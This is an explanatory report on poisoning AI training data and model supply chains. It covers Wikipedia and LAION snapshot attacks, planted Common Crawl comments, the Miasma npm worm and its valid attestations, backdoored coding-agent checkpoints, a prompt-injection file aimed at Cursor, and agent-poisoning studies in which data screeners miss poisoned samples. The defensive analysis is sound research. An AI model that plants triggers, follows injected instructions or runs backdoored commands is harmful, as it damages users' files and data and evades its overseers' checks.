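For Wikipedia, the team proposed reading the articles in random order over a longer period. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If a snapshot took 24 hours, a single false edit at a random time would miss it about 90% of the time:

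1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The team estimates that extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. However, the data would be older, and someone would have to decide whose corrections to trust. Both remedies work less well for articles that few people watch, and neither removes a falsehood that no editor notices.

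### What the maintainers changed

The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But users have to switch the check on, and LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional too. Carlini and colleagues explain that "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

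Two older face datasets already had hashes, but nearly all the download scripts didn't check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The team replied, convincingly, that they were missing for every large dataset of the past decade.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), it stopped making mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and published a new set of exports. The Wikimedia Foundation now recommends these over the older XML files on its *Wikimedia Downloads* page. The new exports come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation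 for the XML file export* (2025). Another Phabricator entry describes the table behind them, which Wikimedia updates daily.

These changes probably help a little. Monthly snapshots halve the number of an attacker's opportunities, and the old timing formula may not apply to exports made from a table, but a regular daily update could also be predictable. The hashes don't protect against a false edit that was already in the article when it was exported. Wikimedia didn't give poisoning as a reason for the changes in its announcements, or mention random order or a waiting period.

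Wikimedia also sells a data feed, Wikimedia Enterprise, that could help developers screen edits. For each article, it includes details about the latest editor and a score for how likely other editors are to revert the change. In Wikimedia's example, an experienced user's attempt to simplify one table cell has a 72% risk of being reverted. A developer who excluded every edit that scored that high would probably lose many good ones.

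### Planted comments in Common Crawl

Hashes and delayed snapshots don't prevent poisoning of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets. There is no trusted earlier copy of the whole web to compare the archive with, and nobody moderates it. Attackers can also add text to pages they don't own, since many pages accept comments.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach Dolma 3, the published training corpus of the OLMo 3 models. They posted nothing on live websites. Instead they took archived pages, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's public processing tools. They calculated the chance of inclusion as

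P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page kept)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The estimate that 3.4% of pages have comments comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. The software that converts web pages to plain text captured 71.9% of the planted comments. Three filters then ran in sequence. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Out of a million pages, 34,000 would have comments, about 24,400 of those would still contain the planted text after conversion, and about 1,340 would reach the corpus.

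Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because 0.13% is a share of the crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. It also assumes that an attacker can post wherever comments appear. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages survived filtering at the same rate, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Spam protection that isn't visible in the archived page could lower it further.

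The 0.13% figure also understates the success rate of an attacker who targets pages with comments, because it includes pages without them. An accepted comment has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus. An attacker would need about 6,300 accepted comments on pages that Common Crawl later visits to insert 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Automated posting makes that feasible. Inserting the half a million documents in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment would take more than 12 million comments.

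Attackers can't use adverts to get text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in archived pages but no text adverts, because the adverts load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run.

The team also tested having a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, a step that some developers have added. Planted claims about companies survived the rewriting in 65% of documents, but a trigger string survived in only 7% and random characters in about 1%. Rewriting could therefore be a useful defence against backdoors with odd triggers but a poor one against ordinary falsehoods. An everyday trigger, such as Hu and colleagues' file path, might survive better than a nonsense string.

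### How much survived fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would affect a model by pretraining models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text mixed with claims that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the company the attacker promoted than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. Finally, the team fine-tuned every model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

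The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, compared with a clean model of the same size. The percentages at the top are the share of pretraining tokens that were poisoned.

| Model size | 0.1% poison, after pretraining | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after pretraining | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
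| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At the higher dose, about 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. In these tests, the claims were written as a labelled exchange between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily find. When the team removed the labels, so that the text looked more like a real comment, the largest model showed no remaining preference after fine-tuning.

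The lower dose, 0.001%, is more realistic. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, an attacker who posted one on every page with comments, 0.13% of all pages, would contribute only about 0.007% of the text. At 0.001%, the effect after pretraining grew with model size. The larger models were also trained on more text, so the largest received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data.

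The fading of planted opinions is encouraging, although the largest model was small by current standards. Backdoors can't be relied on to fade too, because clean post-training made Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor more effective.

### What published filters give an attacker

Anyone can download Dolma 3's filters, so an attacker could test comments against them before posting. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims and revise them over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, but the share of comments that passed did not rise significantly.

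The filters judge whole pages, so the wording of a short comment probably makes little difference. This would explain why the false claim passed and why further rewriting didn't help. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones.

An attacker would probably gain more by using the filters to choose pages. The attacker could test each page before commenting to see whether it was likely to be kept, and skip the 94.5% that would fail. This would make each comment up to 18 times as likely to reach the corpus. The team didn't test this and says that how much attackers could gain from the published information remains an open question.

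The same openness let researchers make the 5.5% estimate and identify specific fixes. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments when converting pages to text, or filtering them separately from the main article. Developers could also give less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and compare successive crawls to find new comments. Since 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, stricter rules on that platform could protect much of the web. The estimate applies only to Dolma 3's pipeline, and outsiders can't measure whether a company's private filters do better or worse.

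### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B contained 5.8 billion links to images and, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, was a source for leading image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Its index was public, so David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could examine it without LAION's help. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel reported links to child sexual abuse images. LAION (2024) gives the number of suspected links as 1,008 and acknowledges that its filters had missed them. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

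The clean-up relied on hashes that LAION had computed in response to Carlini and colleagues' paper. Child-protection organisations in the UK and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their web addresses, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with its own hashes and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. People with an old copy can delete every entry that isn't in the new index. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the difference between the two versions doesn't show which links were illegal.

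LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to these organisations, because many of the links were probably dead. But the matching found only exact copies of known images, because any change to an image file, such as resizing, changes its hash. This is also why so many harmless CC-3M images failed their check.

Openness did not prevent the problem, as more than a year passed between the dataset's collection and Thiel's report. LAION complains that it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Cleaning the index also does not fix models that developers have already trained. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group wanted anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

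The audit is only partial evidence that openness helps against poisoning. There is no sign that anyone planted these images to corrupt a model, and experts already had lists of them. A poisoner's images would probably be new and so not on any list. An auditor would need another reason to suspect them, such as a change of domain owner or a trigger recovered from a trained model.

Amazon's experience shows how hard it is to check a similar finding in private training data. The company scans public web data before training on it, and in 2025 it reported more than a million items of suspected child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that officials complained Amazon had not told them where the material came from. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high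 volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a director at the centre called the number an outlier and said she had little idea what explained it.

In an April letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) explained that human reviewers had found 99.60% of the 1,098,047 reports to be false positives and had confirmed 4,376. The original count was therefore about 250 times too high, and outsiders could not have discovered this themselves. Still, Amazon removed the flagged material before training, whereas LAION's filters had let some through. Amazon also says it gave the centre the web addresses it had for confirmed images.

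### Whether secrecy would have helped

Keeping LAION's index secret would have made the lapsed-domain attack much harder, because an attacker who can't see the index doesn't know which domains to buy. But users need the addresses in the index to download the images, so LAION couldn't share the dataset without sharing the index. Hash checks stop the same attack while leaving the index open to auditors, but they also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons.

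Hiding the use of Wikipedia as a source would achieve little, because any attacker would guess that developers use it. It would be more useful to hide when the software reads each article. Reading the articles in random order would do this without concealing what the dataset contains.

Secrecy protects even less against planted comments. The attacker Graf and colleagues describe doesn't know which pages a developer will use, so he or she posts widely. A company that publishes nothing about its training data still collects text from the same public web. Keeping filters private would make it harder for an attacker to choose pages that will pass them, but the attacker could use Dolma 3's filters as a rough guide.

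Keeping the data secret would also have prevented Thiel's audit and Graf and colleagues' estimate. A tool such as OLMoTrace would have nothing to search when someone found a suspicious phrase in a model's output. Keeping a dataset's contents secret therefore seems to do more harm than good, while hiding the exact timing of a snapshot hardly hinders auditors.

Users of a published index still depend on its maintainer. An intruder who took over the maintainer's website could give one user a different index, with hashes that matched the poisoned images. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of every address, caption and hash, like the logs of websites' security certificates. Users could then check that they had all received the same index.

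## Signed records of where models and data came from

Software developers already use a public log, like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed for image datasets, to publish signed statements about how they built each package. The same tools can sign AI models. In June 2026, attackers who had taken over a GitHub account released Red Hat software packages containing a worm called Miasma, with valid signed statements. The statements were also accurate, which helped investigators but did not protect anyone who checked only the signature. A poisoned model can likewise have a complete and truthful record.

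### From one dataset to one model

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an open-weights model on clinical notes from three wards and wants other hospitals to be able to check the result. Its staff could do this in five steps:

1. They compute a cryptographic hash of every file involved, including the notes, the base model, the training program and the finished model.
2. They write an attestation, a statement that lists these hashes and explains who ran the training and how.
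3. They sign the attestation with a private key that only they hold.
4. They publish it in a log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
5. Before loading the model, another hospital checks the signature, hashes its own copy of the file and compares the details with what it expected.

If H is the hash function, the two automatic checks in the last step are

Verify(public key, attestation, signature) = true

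H(downloaded file) = hash in the attestation

The first check establishes that the holder of the key signed this exact statement, and the second that the file is the one it describes. Shortened to two characters, the hashes might look like this:

| File | Hash | Recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | a1 | Exports from wards A, B and C |
| Finished model | d9 | Notes a1, base model b7, training program c4 |

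If someone changes a single weight after release, the file no longer matches d9 and the check fails. If the group later discovers that an intruder had access to ward C's system, it can search the log for a1 and find every model trained on those notes. But if the intruder's false notes were already in the export when the staff hashed and signed it, every check still passes.

### Attestations, model signatures and bills of materials

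SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known standard for attestations about software. Its introduction compares the protections to a tamper-evident seal and a factory stamp that identifies the build service. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the attestation. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated so they can't interfere with one another or access the signing keys.

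Model signing ties a model's files to their publisher but need not include anything about how the model was trained. A large model usually consists of many files, including weights and settings, so the publisher signs a list of all their hashes.

A machine-learning bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. The list can be incomplete or false, but signing it shows who made the claims.

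Outsiders can verify claims about software more thoroughly than claims about training. In a post about a forerunner of Miasma, SLSA (2026) recommends independent "rebuilders", who rebuild a package from the same source and compare the results. Rebuilding a model means repeating the training, which is expensive for a large model and usually doesn't produce identical weights, so outsiders have to take most statements about training on trust.

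### How Miasma got valid attestations

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 such versions. Installing one ran a hidden script, part of a worm, that searched the machine for access keys to GitHub, npm and cloud services. The worm used stolen keys to publish infected versions of other packages.

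Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised account on GitHub, the site where its developers keep their code. Ars Technica's *Dozens of Red Hat packages backdoored through its official NPM channel* (2026) described the cause as compromised npm accounts, but Red Hat's explanation fits the technical evidence better because the attackers didn't need an npm password.

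*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains how the attackers published infected npm packages through Red Hat's repository. Under trusted publishing, GitHub gives a running build job a temporary credential that identifies the code repository and the workflow, a file of build instructions. If these match the project's settings, npm accepts the package. Red Hat required a review of every change to its main branch, but the attackers avoided this by creating a new branch, a separate line of development within the repository. They added a counterfeit workflow with the expected filename to the new branch, and the job then published the infected packages.

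Trusted publishing also generated a SLSA attestation automatically, and Sigstore, a public signing service, recorded it in its log. Snyk calls this provenance "technically correct" because Red Hat's repository had built the package. The attestation for one package that Proulx examined included the branch name, oidc-61fff775, and that branch had existed for about a second. A user who accepted only packages built from a release branch would have rejected the package. In this early analysis, Proulx inferred npm's settings from the fact that publishing from arbitrary branches had worked.

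Three weeks earlier, attackers had defeated the same kind of attestation in another way, targeting TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages. The worm went on to infect packages from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA, the attackers planted code in storage that several build jobs shared. The official release job loaded this code, which copied the job's temporary credential from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch.

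| Check | TanStack, May | Red Hat, June |
|---|---|---|
| Signature is valid | passed | passed |
| Repository is the expected one | passed | passed |
| Workflow filename is the expected one | passed | passed |
| Branch is the main or release branch | passed | failed |
| Build job finished successfully | failed | not reported |

Standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the job that published a package succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have revealed the TanStack attack within minutes.

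Tenable describes the Miasma attestations as Build Level 3 and says that the worm defeated the highest tier of verification, but SLSA's post puts npm's built-in attestations at Level 2 and argues that Level 3 isolation would have prevented the TanStack attack. Isolation would probably not have stopped the Red Hat attack, because the attackers wrote the workflow themselves and had no need to break into another job. Requiring evidence of code review would have been more likely to stop it. SLSA's newer Source Track provides for such evidence, covering who made each change and whether the required review took place. Proulx also points to a new npm option that holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, but projects have to switch it on.

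As it spread, the worm produced attestations that Microsoft calls "forged". Microsoft also says the worm obtained them through Sigstore, so the signatures themselves were presumably genuine.

### Investigation and recall

The attestations became more useful once people knew about the attack. The attackers deleted their branches and npm removed the packages, but Sigstore's permanent log still links the packages to the branch and the exact version of the code that produced them. Proulx combined these entries with GitHub's activity records and found that someone had used the stolen account over about nine and a half hours. Most of the later activity happened after the most detailed public report of the attack was last updated.

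For a recall, people need to know exactly which versions to look for. Many JavaScript projects keep a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package they installed. Microsoft advised developers to compare their lockfiles and build logs with its list of malicious versions. Such a list has to be complete, however. Microsoft's includes two malicious versions of a package called vulnerabilities-client, while Proulx's includes three.

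Red Hat used its own dependency records to check whether any product contained a bad version, and by 3 June it was telling customers that they didn't need to act. It was also fortunate that it had released no version of the affected web console during the attack, and that it strips installation scripts from packages before using them in the console. Blocking installation scripts would not have helped in a later campaign that Microsoft described, because the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package.

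Within days, the attackers also found a route that didn't use packages, so package attestations didn't cover it. They planted files in source repositories that made programming tools run the malware when a developer opened the repository's folder. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists files aimed at Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. The Cursor file was a prompt injection that told the AI agent to run a setup script. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories, including AI sample projects, in 105 seconds.

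The attackers had used the same Microsoft contributor's account in May. According to *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, they uploaded a package directly to PyPI, the Python registry, bypassing the project's build system. Requiring an attestation from that build system would have blocked the upload, if the project normally provided one.

### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Malware scanners can search Miasma's packages for malicious code, but a poisoned model may contain no such code and only generate it when used. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files from behaviour trained into its weights. A model with either problem can still carry a valid signature.

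*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that attackers can use poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, to run commands on a developer's computer. Three of the same researchers also co-wrote *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of one such attack. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weights coding model to respond to a trigger, then publishes it. When an agent using the model later reads a file or web page containing the trigger, it issues a command that the surrounding software carries out, such as deleting the user's files or installing a hidden program.

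The attacker first fine-tunes the model on poisoned coding sessions, some paired with copies that lack the trigger, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger alone. This makes the model somewhat worse at coding, so the attacker then uses reinforcement learning on clean tasks to restore its skills. In tests of two models, three agent programs and three kinds of damage, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. Some of the backdoored models did better on standard benchmarks than the clean ones. A model card advertising improved coding performance would therefore be true, and it would give people a reason to download the poisoned model.

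Syros and colleagues note that users know little about a checkpoint's training data and that no established procedure can certify it as free of backdoors. Signing solves neither problem. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model could truthfully sign it as its publisher, and the signature would prove only that nobody had altered the file since it was signed.

The reasoning that such models write before they act may be more revealing. The attack almost never worked unless the training examples taught the model to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning. In one example, the reasoning mentions both the trigger and the attacker's command (the payload). A user who kept logs of this reasoning could search them for such remarks, even if the agent's final reply mentioned only the requested task.

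Signing is much more useful against a technique called Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker can use it to create a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). If someone passes off the edited file as the original, its hash won't match the one the developer signed. If the attacker presents it as a new fine-tuned model, there is no earlier hash to match. A truthful record of the base model would still let an investigator compare the two sets of weights, and an edit to fewer than ten neurons would stand out from ordinary fine-tuning. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could identify the unusual edits.

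### What the tests in *Malice in Agentland* found

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three ways of poisoning an agent so that it would leak user data to an outside server. The agents either handled customer-service conversations or navigated websites. An attacker could supply poisoned training sessions or a backdoored base model, or could poison a website or tool that a stronger "teacher" agent uses while recording training sessions for a smaller model. In the third case, hidden instructions cause the teacher to leak data, and the smaller model learns to do the same.

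The attack on the customer-service agent needed surprisingly few poisoned training sessions. Forty had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100, or 2.5% of the dataset, produced 97.1%. The attack on the web agent needed at least 225 to have any effect, and 454 produced a success rate of 99.1%.

The team then ran four safety models over the training data to see whether they found the poisoned samples. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, then the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

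| Screening model | Web, supplied data | Customer service, supplied data | Web, poisoned site | Customer service, poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

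The only good result was AprielGuard's on the poisoned websites, where the training data contained the attacker's instructions as well as the harmful action. AprielGuard would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. It is unclear how strong a backdoor 370 would have produced, since 225 barely worked and 454 worked almost every time. Boisvert and colleagues consider 370 plenty because 225 had some effect. In the customer-service data, the best screener would have left 158 of 200 poisoned samples, well above the 100 that had been enough.

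Fine-tuning a backdoored base model on thousands of clean samples also failed to remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% in customer service and at 100% on the web. However, these base models had unusually strong backdoors because half or a quarter of their earlier training samples were poisoned.

The weight-based detector, *Watch the Weights*, starts from the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, like the SVD method used on the AuditBench models. It then flags any task on which the model's activations along those directions fall outside the normal range. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

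1.00 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

So an alarm in customer service is only slight evidence of an attack, and an alarm on the web is no evidence at all. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration data. In the customer-service test, most of the examples used to define "normal" were general tool calls, so legitimate airline requests looked abnormal. A detailed record of the training data could help an auditor choose better examples, though the team didn't test this.

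Checking each of the agent's actions as it worked gave mixed results. GPT-5 mini, used as the judge, caught all the web attacks with no false alarms. In customer service, it caught no attacks and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Sending data to an outside address can be a normal part of customer service, so recognising a leak requires understanding the whole conversation.

Boisvert and colleagues call for "rigorous security vetting of data collection pipelines and model supply chains", but they did not test signatures or provenance records. Such records would have done little to prevent the attack on the teacher agent. A signed record could correctly name the teacher, its software and the websites it visited, and the hidden instructions would still have entered the dataset. But if the record linked every training session to a web address, a developer who later learned that a site was malicious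 could remove all the sessions that came from it. That would be more reliable than using AprielGuard to find them.

### Which attacks a signature would stop

| Attack on a model | Would checking signatures stop it? | What a good record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copy under a look-alike name, as in *PoisonGPT* | Yes, if the real laboratory signs its models and the user checks for its exact identity | The original file for comparison |
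| Edited copy passed off as the original, as with Lazarus | Yes, if the user has the developer's signed hash | The base model, which helps locate the edit |
| Release through a stolen account, as with Miasma | No | An unusual branch, time or build job |
| Backdoored model from a malicious supplier | No | The account responsible |
| Poisoned web text in pretraining | No | Which other models used the same data |
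| Poisoned site or tool used by a teacher agent | No | Which training sessions to remove |

Signing therefore protects against tampering with a finished model, but not against poisoning during training. Hu and colleagues put their backdoor into an agent through web text alone, and an honest developer would have signed the finished model without knowing the backdoor was there. The entries in the last column also depend on how detailed the records are.

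An attestation can also record test results. SLSA describes signed vulnerability scans for software and signed summaries in which a trusted verifier checks several records and publishes a single verdict. A model-sharing site could similarly run Microsoft's backdoor scanner on a model and sign the result together with the hash of the scanned file. A hospital could then see who had tested its copy and how, without the expertise to run the scan itself. The signature would make the result traceable, but the scanner could still be wrong. The site would also have to repeat the scan after every update, because the new file would have a different hash.

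## What EU documentation rules would reveal about a poisoned model

A signature can show who wrote a record, but the record may still be too vague to help. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training data and keep a fuller description for regulators. Neither document would reveal 250 poisoned web pages, because both describe whole datasets and websites instead of single pages. An investigator who had already found the pages could use the documents to work out which models to check. The Act's explicit duty to guard against data poisoning covers only high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

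### Datasheets and model cards

Much of today's documentation practice goes back to two proposals from 2018. In one of them, *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) pointed out that every electronic component comes with a datasheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and proposed the same for datasets. Their template has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected and processed, its suitable uses, and who distributes and maintains it.

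The other proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), introduced a similar document for trained models. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), its nine sections cover basic details of the model, its intended use, the data used to train it, the data used to evaluate it, the factors considered in testing, the metrics, the numerical results, any ethical concerns, and any caveats or recommendations. The main aim was to let people compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy. Security had little place in either format. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviewed the literature, concluded that existing documentation standards leave security out, and proposed adding a security section to both formats.

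### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as biometric identification, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's text of *Article 10*, on data governance, requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for collecting data and establishing its origin, to check the data for harmful biases, and to make it as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't mention deliberate tampering, though a planted falsehood would presumably count as an error.

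Article 11 requires a technical file, and *Annex IV* sets out its contents. The file must include datasheets that give the provenance of the training data and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and the cybersecurity measures in place, and include signed and dated test reports.

Only Article 15 deals with attacks directly. It requires measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, adversarial examples and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The last of these would cover a hospital system built on a backdoored open model. But the article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or specify a test, and researchers have no reliable general test for backdoors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.)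 identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which contains the corresponding provisions for the most advanced general-purpose models.

For general-purpose models, *Article 53* requires three documents. The first is technical documentation, which the developer must give to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI sets out what this documentation must contain, and Better Regulation (2024) reproduces the relevant part. The developer must describe the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how it obtained, selected and filtered them, and its measures for detecting unsuitable sources.

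The second document is for companies that intend to build the model into their own products. Annex XII requires it to cover the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation, but not the number of data points or the checks for unsuitable sources. The third is the public summary of training content.

Developers of free and open-source models must publish the summary, but they don't have to produce the first two documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks. A hospital that downloads an ordinary open-source model may therefore have no legal right to more detail than the public gets.

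The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, which gives developers a standard way to prepare the first two documents. According to The Decoder, the form's subjects include architecture, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. One field, which Dastra reproduces, is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash. Like a signed record, this evidence could expose an edited copy of the model but not poisoned training data.

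### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has supervised and enforced them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but must explain the gaps.

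The rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 10, 11 and 15, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

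The amending regulation also changed how companies can comply. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form for the technical file. High-risk systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It is not yet clear whether companies that take this route will look for poisoned data.

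| Document | Who sees it | How finely it describes the data | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or model card | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | As finely as its author chooses | Voluntary |
| Public summary (Article 53) | Everyone | Large public datasets by name, the top 10% of crawled domains, three size bands | Yes, with a delay for older models |
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Type and provenance, number of data points, selection and filtering methods | Yes |
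| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Type and provenance, curation methods | Yes |
| Model Documentation Form | The same readers as the two documents above | Much as in Annexes XI and XII | Voluntary |
| Technical file for a high-risk system (Annex IV) | National authorities and the bodies that certify products | Datasheets with provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning | No |

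### A test with 250 pages

Suppose a developer trains a model on five billion web pages from 20 million domains, with an average of 1,000 tokens per page. An attacker has planted 250 poisoned pages, each on a different small site. That many documents were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The poisoned pages make up one page in 20 million, or 250,000 tokens out of five trillion.

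The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the template that the public summary must follow. In the first relevant field, the developer ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text. The middle box covers one billion to ten trillion tokens, so the developer would tick it with or without the poison.

The next field lists large public datasets. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If all five trillion tokens came from public datasets, the threshold would be

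0.03 × 5,000,000,000,000 = 150 billion tokens

which is 600,000 times the size of the poison. Even if the attacker had published the 250 pages as a dataset of their own, the developer wouldn't have to name it.

The most detailed field covers text the developer collected with its own crawler, software that visits websites and copies their pages. The developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each, here two million domains. (Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.) If the attacker's sites were of typical size, about 25 of them would be on the list, but they are small, so the real number would probably be lower.

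But a reader can't pick out the 25 sites the attacker used from a list of two million. The template doesn't require details of individual pages, and the sites may be respectable blogs with one planted comment each. If the attacker had used Wikipedia instead, the list would correctly include Wikipedia but give no sign of the attack.

The documentation given to regulators would not reveal the poisoning either. With 250 poisoned pages, the number of data points would be 5,000,000,000 instead of 4,999,999,750, and a regulator would have no clean figure to compare it with. The description of the filters would still be accurate, because the poisoned pages passed them. The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on the summary. But it checks whether the summary meets the requirements, and does not examine the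 training data work by work.

A larger, clumsier attack might be noticed. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor took about half a million documents. If an attacker put that many on a single unknown domain, the domain's name would appear on the list, and a reader might question it. But the template doesn't require the developer to sort the list or give each domain's size, so the name might not stand out. An attacker could also spread the documents over many sites.

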